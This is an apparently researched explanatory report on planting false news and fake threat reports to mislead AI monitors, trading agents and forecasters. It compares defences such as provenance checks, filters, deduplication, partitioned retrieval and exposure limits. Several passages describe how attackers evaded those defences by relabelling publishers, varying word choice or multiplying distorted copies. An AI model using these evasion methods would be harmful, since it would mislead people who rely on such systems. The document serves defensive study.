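News of software flaws often appears on social media and similar sources before it reaches official databases, according to *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018), so security teams have a reason to read unvetted posts rather than wait for the official entry. Their monitoring software collects reports of flaws, malware and hacking groups, which the industry calls threat intelligence, and can pass what it finds to programs that raise alerts.

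In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues tested whether a language model could write convincing false reports. They further trained GPT-2, already a small model at the time, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. They then gave it the first sentence of a genuine report and let it write the rest. One result described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian.

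Ten security professionals with an average of 15 years' experience each judged 28 genuine texts and 28 generated ones. They caught only 60 of the 280 fakes they were shown. They accepted 79 percent of the fakes as true, compared with 74 percent of the genuine texts, and were right 47.5 percent of the time overall, slightly worse than tossing a coin. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8 percent, which doesn't match its own counts.)

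The experts could not use a search engine, which is how most of them would normally check a claim. The test therefore shows that they had trouble judging from the writing alone whether a report was genuine, but not that they would have acted on the reports at work. Today's models make fluent writing an even less reliable sign that a report is genuine.

Ranade and colleagues also fed a generated report to software that builds a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as an attack and the methods it used. The report was about the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders hid malicious code in the company's widely used software. The knowledge graph software recorded two invented methods, one of which was a user clicking an icon. When the researchers queried the database for attacks that used that method, it returned the SolarWinds hack.

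The correct entries stayed in the database, so a search for the hack's methods returned both true and false ones. This mix may be harder to notice than a database that is plainly wrong. But the demonstration used one report, and the researchers did not measure how many later alerts would have been wrong or whether a real intrusion would have gone unnoticed. They kept the fake reports on their own computers.

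Ranade and colleagues describe a real-world attack on VirusTotal, a public website where anyone can upload a suspicious file for antivirus programs to examine. Researchers at the security company McAfee documented the attack. The attacker uploaded many altered versions of one piece of ransomware, and intrusion-detection systems that relied on VirusTotal's data classified them all as that ransomware family. This is evidence that security software takes in what strangers upload, but the attacker planted files, not written reports, so it is not evidence that a false article would have the same effect.

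Newer tests mostly measure how useful language models are for this work. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) cites a study in which chatbots sorted Twitter posts by whether they concerned a security threat and scored up to 0.94 out of 1, on a measure that penalises both missed threats and false alarms. The score doesn't show whether the chatbots could recognise an invented threat, because selecting a well-written false report would count as correct. *CyberThreat-Eval* concludes that people still need to oversee the results. Janku, Xiao and Caris, in *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, point to a gap in research on detecting fabricated reports and propose using language models to check them.

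### From a news article to an outbreak alert

Health authorities, like security teams, search the news for early warnings, since a local newspaper may report unexplained deaths before any official notice. The World Health Organization leads the largest such effort, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which governments use daily, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*. More than 110 countries and around 30 organisations and networks use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. EIOS announced in its newsletter that a new version launched in October 2025 added AI, more data sources and a better multilingual interface.

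Disease-monitoring systems such as HealthMap, created by researchers at Boston Children's Hospital, work in broadly similar ways. Software collects news articles and official notices and searches them for mentions of diseases or symptoms in many languages. It records the place, the date and any case count, and groups articles that seem to describe the same event. The result is a signal that gives someone reason to investigate whether an outbreak exists.

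Suppose someone publishes an article about twelve invented deaths from a haemorrhagic fever in a small town. It would probably pass the automated steps, since it contains a disease, a place and a number. Software that recognises ten copies as the same story would count them as one event, but ten differently worded versions might look like a growing outbreak. An epidemiologist would then read the signal and could call the district hospital to check.

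The International Health Regulations, a treaty on the international spread of disease, require the WHO to consult the country concerned and try to get an unofficial report verified before acting on it. The country has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. Doctors can also send samples from patients to a laboratory, but an invented outbreak would have no patients to sample. Because these checks don't depend on anything the attacker can publish, disease monitors have a major advantage over a trading agent that has only its news feed.

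An official denial isn't enough to show that a report of an outbreak is false, because health bodies monitor the news partly to catch outbreaks that governments sometimes conceal. A false report about a secretive country could therefore take longer to resolve than one about a country that lets investigators in. A neighbouring government or an airline might also react to the first alert before it has been checked.

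An attacker could instead try to overload the investigators. If a team receives 100 signals a day, can check only 20 and has no way to rank them, each signal has a 20 percent chance of being checked. Adding 100 fabricated signals a day cuts that chance to 10 percent, even for a signal of a real outbreak. Teams do rank their signals, so the effect would be smaller if the fakes were easy to recognise.

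### Speed, second sources and the cost of error

| | Intelligence | Cybersecurity | Disease surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before action | Minutes in a crisis, often weeks otherwise | Seconds if software blocks something automatically, hours or days if a person decides | Usually hours or days |
| Evidence from outside the web | Satellites, intercepted messages, informants | The organisation's own network records, the suspicious program itself | Hospitals, health ministries, laboratory samples |
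| Cost of a false alarm | Wasted effort, or escalation in a crisis | Wasted time, or a blocked service | An unnecessary investigation, or lost trade and travel |
| Cost of a missed event | A surprise attack | A break-in | An outbreak that spreads |

Cybersecurity leaves the least time to check a report when software acts on it automatically, but a security team can often find the evidence in its own systems, for example by testing whether a reported flaw exists in its copy of a program. An intelligence analyst may have more kinds of evidence but less control over them, because a satellite has to pass over the right place and an informant may have read the same false article.

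In all three fields a missed event can cost far more than a false alarm, so it makes sense to investigate even doubtful reports. Suppose an investigation costs $10,000 and would prevent $10 million of damage if the outbreak were real. It is worthwhile if:

probability that the report is true × $10,000,000 > $10,000

The probability only has to exceed 0.1 percent, so a planted report needs very little credibility to set off an investigation. If a travel ban costs $5 million and would prevent the same damage, the probability has to exceed 50 percent. A health ministry can therefore let a weak report trigger a phone call, as long as the report alone cannot trigger the ban. The same applies to a security program that can either send an engineer an alert about a server or disconnect it, and to an intelligence tool whose summary can lead to a request for a satellite image or an order to move troops.

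## Defences and what they cost

An operator can try to stop the false report of a factory fire when a crawler collects it, when the model reads it, when the system compares it with other reports, or just before the system acts. Attacks on any one monitor are probably rare, so a defence's effects on days without an attack matter as much as the number of planted articles it stops.

### Checking who published an item

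The simplest check when collecting articles is an allow-list of approved publishers. Lu and Zhang limited one of their forecasters to the 2,000 most frequent of the roughly 10,600 publishers in their archive. Five false articles from obscure websites then flipped 14 percent of forecasts, about as many as flip by chance, compared with 74 percent without the list. Ordinary forecasts were no less accurate with the list, although excluding local newspapers might matter more for a monitor that covers small towns.

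The defence failed when Lu and Zhang relabelled the same articles with the names of approved publishers. The articles flipped 77 percent of forecasts, because the defence checked only the publisher name given in each article. An operator needs provenance, which is evidence from outside the item of who published it and when. One example is the web address the crawler copied the article from. A feed that the publisher signs with a secret digital key is stronger evidence.

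Checking provenance does not prevent an approved publisher from carrying false content. Zhang and Stadie note that an allow-list would probably admit paid press-release services, which the attacker they consider can use. They cite a fake Walmart release that one such service, GlobeNewswire, distributed in September 2021. The price of the cryptocurrency Litecoin rose about 30 percent before Walmart denied the story.

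Wang and Saxena suggest that a trading agent could go further and act only on claims that the company itself has signed or filed, for example in EDGAR, the SEC's public archive. But in a case that Zhang and Stadie cite, somebody filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon in EDGAR in May 2015, and Avon's shares rose 20 percent. A filing number shows which account submitted a document, but that account need not belong to the company the document is about. Wang and Saxena also acknowledge that the first genuine reports of an event are usually unsigned, so an agent that waits for a signature would react late.

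The best-known form of signed provenance for photographs and video is the content credential, a standard from a coalition called C2PA. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of who made the file, when, and how it was edited. These records are optional, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots and most uploads strip them. A missing credential is therefore no evidence of a fake, and a monitor that required credentials would discard most genuine pictures.

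A valid credential shows only that nobody has changed the record since the holder of a particular key signed it. The record can still be false, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains. An attacker can also remove a record and attach a new one with different claims. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that the standard does not protect every part of a file and was not designed to establish authenticity. Credentials could still expose some errors, such as a 2019 photograph of a fire that resurfaces as news. They would not have helped against the US energy secretary's mistaken post about the tanker, because it came from his account.

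### Filters and false alarms

A filter at the reading step judges each passage by its text. In Zhang and Stadie's test, models flagged 98 percent of fabricated passages and 46 percent of genuine ones. How useful such a filter is depends on how common fabrications are. If one passage in 100 is fabricated, the expected numbers are:

flagged fabrications = 1 × 0.98 = 0.98

flagged genuine passages = 99 × 0.46 ≈ 45.5

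fabricated share of everything flagged = 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 45.5) ≈ 2 percent

At two minutes per flagged passage, a person would need about an hour and a half to find the one fabrication. The filter could flag only about 1 percent of genuine news if even half of the flagged passages were to be fabrications. GLM-5.3 Flash flagged the least genuine news, 20 percent, but missed 8 percent of the fabrications. Claude Sonnet 5 missed no fabrications but flagged 68 percent of genuine news.

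The models can distinguish fabricated passages from genuine ones to some extent. When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they identified it 94 percent of the time. But an operator does not know in advance how many passages are false, and on most days none are.

Zhang and Stadie then had three of the models delete whatever they flagged before making a forecast. This cut the reversal rate from 74 to 23 percent, not far above the rate at which forecasts reverse by chance. The filter removed almost every invented article, but it also removed 34 percent of the genuine passages and 47 percent of the fresh genuine articles that the researchers added as a comparison. A model cannot check new events against its training, so the filter discards the most recent news most often.

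The filter changed 27 percent of decisions when no attack was under way. Rerunning the unprotected system changed 18 percent, so the filter accounts for about 9 percentage points. Accuracy did not measurably fall, though the test was too small to detect a change of a few points. The clearer drawback was that the system became more cautious. Only 37 percent of the forecasts that had been large enough to trade on were still large enough and in the same direction after filtering.

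A genuine article with one altered fact was much harder to catch than an invented one. The filter removed only 35 percent of these altered articles, and they reversed 32 percent of opposed forecasts whether or not the filter was on. The operator still gains something from the filter, because without it an attacker could reverse 74 percent with an invented article.

Other filters check for signs that a machine wrote the text. One such sign is low perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. Machine-written text tends to score low because language models mostly generate likely words. The planted articles in Lu and Zhang's experiments had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A cut-off that removed 5 percent of genuine articles also removed all the planted ones. This worked far better than asking a model to judge the articles.

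That advantage disappeared when Lu and Zhang generated the articles with more random word choices. The median rose to 5.8, the filter caught 31 percent, and the articles that survived flipped 67 percent of forecasts. Because perplexity measures style, this filter could also remove accurate reports that a newsroom wrote with AI and let through lies written by a person.

Wang and Saxena argue that software that examines only the text cannot separate a false report of a chief executive's arrest from a true one, because the two can have the same wording. They recommend comparing defences at the same rate of false alarms on realistic news, because a filter can always stop more attacks by also blocking more genuine news.

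### Why five copies count as one report

If the text of a report cannot settle whether it is true, a second report might, provided that it has a separate origin. Suppose a forecaster gives the factory fire a 10 percent chance before reading any news. A report of a fire appears 90 percent of the time if there was one and 10 percent of the time if there was not, so it is nine times likelier if the fire happened. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by nine:

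odds before any report = 1 to 9, or 10 percent

odds after one report = 9 to 9, or 50 percent

odds after five independent reports = 9⁵ to 9 = 59,049 to 9, or 99.98 percent

The last line assumes that five reporters each checked for themselves. If four websites copied the fifth, their copies would have appeared whether the original was true or false, so they add no evidence and the probability stays at 50 percent.

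When stories are known to be planted, even the first report of a fire is weaker evidence. If planting raises the chance of seeing such a report when there is no fire from 10 to 30 percent, the report is only three times as likely when there is a fire as when there isn't, and the probability of a fire after reading it is 25 percent.

The possibility of a coordinated campaign limits how much agreement among reports can prove. Five honest reporters would all be wrong about a fire once in 100,000 times. But if there is a 1 percent chance that somebody plants all five reports when there is no fire, a campaign is by far the most likely explanation for five false reports. The probability of a fire, given five reports, then drops from 99.98 to about 87 percent.

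Many reports are partly copied and partly independent, for example when a journalist rewrites an agency story and phones one more witness. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much evidence such reports provide in a simple model where each report is right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if they are exact copies.

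An operator can instruct a model to count each source only once, but this can make its answers less accurate. When reports shared a source label but erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they discarded real evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction on such reports, but it did better when the reports were exact copies. The instruction therefore helps only if the operator already has a fair idea of how the reports are related.

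Copying is common in honest news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that at least 18.9 percent had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies it classified were agency stories, articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, or licensed material. Finding a story on ten websites is therefore not a sign of manipulation, but it does little to confirm the story either.

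Some models treat repetition as strong confirmation. Metales and colleagues gave four older models false claims about invented people. When the models saw three identical reprints instead of one report, Llama 3.2's acceptance of the false claims rose from 6 to 71 percent, and phi4's rose from 21 to 90 percent. Adding a note that the reports were all reprints of one story made no significant difference to either model. With the same note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims but also none of the true ones, so it seems to have treated the note as a general warning. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding that paraphrased repetition sometimes persuades models more than distinct supporting documents do.

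Removing the copies before the model reads them worked better than explaining them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the model only one report from each group of copies. This cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 57–67 percent to 9 percent when the attacker used plain copies, and to 14 percent when a language model had reworded them. Phi4 still accepted 34 percent when the rewrites also contained invented details. The defence also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. For phi4 at least, that loss is small compared with that of a filter that discards a third of genuine passages.

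Ordinary duplicate detection, which compares wording, found none of the rewritten copies. Metales and colleagues caught most of them by measuring how many of the names, numbers and quotations in a later article were missing from the earlier one. A rewrite adds few, whereas a reporter who investigates independently usually adds another witness or figure. The test caught 91 percent of rewrites by the language model phi4 and wrongly linked only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught 17 percent of pairs in which journalists had reworked the same source, so one press release can still look like several confirmations. It also cannot detect two websites that agree on a lie and write it up separately.

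Requiring a fixed number of reports is a poor defence. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, accepting claims after three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims. Counting a claim's original sources is closer to what careful journalists do. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a test that groups sources by the interview, measurement or dataset behind them, and gives no credit to a summary that only states that several outlets reported something.

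### Splitting the evidence into groups

Partitioned retrieval means splitting the retrieved pages into separate groups, answering from each, and combining the answers. Zhang and Stadie divided their archive into eight groups, made one forecast from each, and reported the median. A single planted article is in only one group, so it can mislead only one of the eight forecasts, which barely moves the median. To control the result, an attacker has to reach more than half of the groups.

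Four invented articles that covered the same event from different angles weakened this defence. Adding the passage filter inside each part stopped them, because it removed nearly all invented articles. A few distorted genuine articles also failed, because those that passed the filter reached too few parts, but sixteen distorted copies defeated the combined defence. The table gives the share of opposed forecasts that reversed. For comparison, about 9 percent reversed when the researchers reran the unprotected eight-forecast system without any planted article.

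| Planted in the archive | Partitioned retrieval | Partitioned retrieval and filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented article | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented articles, different angles | 38% | 11% |
| 4 distorted copies | 17% | 7% |
| 8 distorted copies | 19% | 14% |
| 16 distorted copies | 26% | 18% |

"Defeated" is a strong word for a rise to 18 percent. Zhang and Stadie set the threshold for failure before the test, but the 18 percent figure comes from only 42 questions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 29 percent. Still, the rise with more copies makes sense, because the filter let about half of the distorted copies through, and with 16 copies, 38 percent of the questions had a distorted copy in most of the eight parts.

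The combination needs 48 model calls per forecast instead of one (40 to check passages and eight to forecast). On days without an attack, it discarded 39 percent of the genuine passages and changed 29 percent of the decisions, compared with 9 percent for a simple rerun. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62 to 76 percent. Partitioning alone also reduced the response to a fresh genuine article by about a third, for the same reason it works against a fresh false one.

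Lu and Zhang found that splitting the evidence can improve ordinary forecasts. Their method made one forecast from each article and one from no article, then took the median. Without an attack, the Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222, because their small models had been overreacting to heavy coverage. One planted article had almost no effect, but five flipped 52 percent of the final forecasts because they supplied five of the about seven individual forecasts used to find the median.

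Simple systems that search the open web can use partitioned retrieval. Zhang and Stadie conclude that only operators who control their own archive can use it, because nobody can divide the open web into parts. But Lu and Zhang's method separates articles after the search has found them, which an operator can do with any search engine's results. This method would be harder to apply to the AIA Forecaster, whose ten agents each run several searches and may all find the same page.

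*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also separates pages after the search. A language model answers the question from each page alone, and a second model checks which answers contradict each other. The system keeps the largest group of pages whose answers agree. If two groups are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked pages. For example, if three pages indicate that the factory is running and two that it has burned down, the system keeps the three.

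Shen and colleagues prove that this method very probably excludes planted pages if they make up no more than a fifth of a large set of results and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. They argue that planting more is hard because search companies have long fought ranking manipulation. This argument is reasonable for a question like which car sells best, but much less so in a data void, where planted pages may be the majority. The system could also discard accurate breaking news. If the factory really did burn down last night, the first accurate report contradicts every page from yesterday.

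### Agents that check and agents that debate

Dividing the work among several agents can protect a trading system, depending on how they share information. Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements on eight stocks with one false item of each kind:

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report separately to an agent that combines their views for a trader | 9% |
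| Three analysts debate for two rounds before a trader decides | 74% |

Debate failed because the analysts repeated the false item to one another until it looked like a consensus. Wang and Saxena then compared each arrangement with its own decisions on ordinary news instead of the single agent's. By this measure, the rate for debate rose to 84 percent, while the rate for the best arrangement stayed at about 10 percent.

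The successful arrangement prevented the trade without detecting the false news. The planted story still appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, but the trader received a hedged summary and declined to act on it. The trader might decline to act on a true report of an arrest for the same reason. Wang and Saxena put the arrangement's false-alarm rate at about zero, but they measured this on ordinary news, which led to a trade in only one of the eight stocks. A test with genuine, dramatic news would show how often this caution stops the trader from acting on true reports.

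Sua and colleagues found a similar benefit in their month of simulated trading in Apple shares. Hostile posts lowered a single agent's return by 5.2 to 6.2 percentage points. The loss was at most 1.3 points when separate agents argued the optimistic and pessimistic cases before another agent combined them, and at most 1.1 points in an arrangement that cross-checked the sources in pairs.

Their agents also had company accounts and ordinary news that the attacker could not alter, whereas Wang and Saxena's three analysts all read the same feed. Adding agents does not add sources, and agents that share a model or an archive may provide much less independent information than you would expect from their number, according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026).

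### Limiting what one report can do

A limit on action works even if every earlier check has failed. Wang and Saxena propose that no single unconfirmed item should be able to change a portfolio by more than a set fraction. Their trading agent typically committed about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power to a false story. With a limit of 5 percent it could commit only $1,000, and if the shares then fell by 10 percent, the owner would lose $100 instead of $1,600. The same limit shrinks the profit from a true report just as much. It also has to apply to each event rather than each article, or sixteen articles about one fire would let the agent commit sixteen times the limit. Wang and Saxena include such a limit in their test software but publish no results for it.

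Whether to wait for confirmation depends on how quickly the news loses its value. Suppose that selling at once saves an investor $1,000 if the report of the fire is true and costs $600 if it is false, because the investor has to buy the shares back after the price recovers. Waiting half an hour for a denial avoids the $600 loss but saves only $300 if the report is true. If p is the probability that the report is true, selling at once is better when:

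p × $1,000 − (1 − p) × $600 > p × $300

Selling immediately is the better choice if p, the probability that the report is true, is above about 46 percent. An investor who puts p at 50 percent should sell, but one who knows that planting is common and puts it at 25 percent should wait. The example assumes that a denial would arrive within half an hour, as it did for United Airlines and the tariff pause, but a small company might not issue one until morning.

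Exchanges can halt trading for everybody, which gives a company time to respond, but in the Audience and United Airlines cases Nasdaq acted only after the shares had plunged. A halt therefore protects people who would have sold next, but it also stops anyone who needs to trade for unrelated reasons. A limit inside each agent, by contrast, reduces the first wave of selling.

A forecasting system can respond to doubtful evidence by reporting more uncertainty. Lu and Zhang recommend widening the forecast when its component forecasts disagree, instead of reporting the median. The median can be 30 percent even when some forecasts are 80 percent or higher, and a trading program might do better to treat such a question as unanswered. This defence fails when all the forecasts rely on the same false article, because then they agree. Lu and Zhang would also compare forecasts with market prices or crowd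 estimates and require confirmation from sources with separate origins, but they did not test these measures together.

Zhang and Stadie suggest that the AIA Forecaster automatically give less weight to an event with only one source. Its supervisor sometimes notes weak sourcing without acting on it, and the rule would make use of those notes without extra model calls. The rule is untested, and it would also give less weight to genuine scoops, which start with one source.

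Human confirmation is the slowest check, but a person can phone the factory to check a report. A sensible compromise is to let the agent trade freely below a limit and ask for approval above it. A customer who has to approve two large trades a month is more likely to investigate each one than a customer who has to approve forty small ones.

### Audits, corrections and search companies

An operator can audit a monitor by adding false articles to a private copy of its archive, which misleads no one. The audit should also include genuine surprises, since a system that ignores all dramatic news would pass a test that contained only hoaxes. Checking the accuracy of past forecasts can miss a successful attack, because the attack may leave average accuracy unchanged. Zhang and Stadie recommend watching the evidence instead, and tracing each forecast to the passages that determined it. If a publisher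 withdrew an article, the operator could then use this record to find and rerun every forecast that relied on it.

Corrections arrive too late for an agent that trades within minutes, but they can help a chatbot or a forecast about next month. Of the chatbots Full Fact tested, only some later corrected their answers, so publishing a correction does not guarantee that a monitor will use it.

Search companies can protect many monitors at once by lowering a site's rank or removing it from results, but their rules against deceptive techniques cover only part of the problem. Google's ban on cloaking, for example, does not apply to a site that shows the same false article to everyone. DFRLab points out that an AI company can also block a known propaganda site whenever its chatbot searches. This takes little effort, but a small blocking experiment with Claude by the Global Disinformation Index suggested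 that the same claims are often available elsewhere.

Developers have to block planted content from training data before they train a model. DFRLab recommends that they first audit archives such as Common Crawl, but warns that the developers who depend most on these archives, including smaller companies and makers of open models, are the least likely to filter them rigorously.
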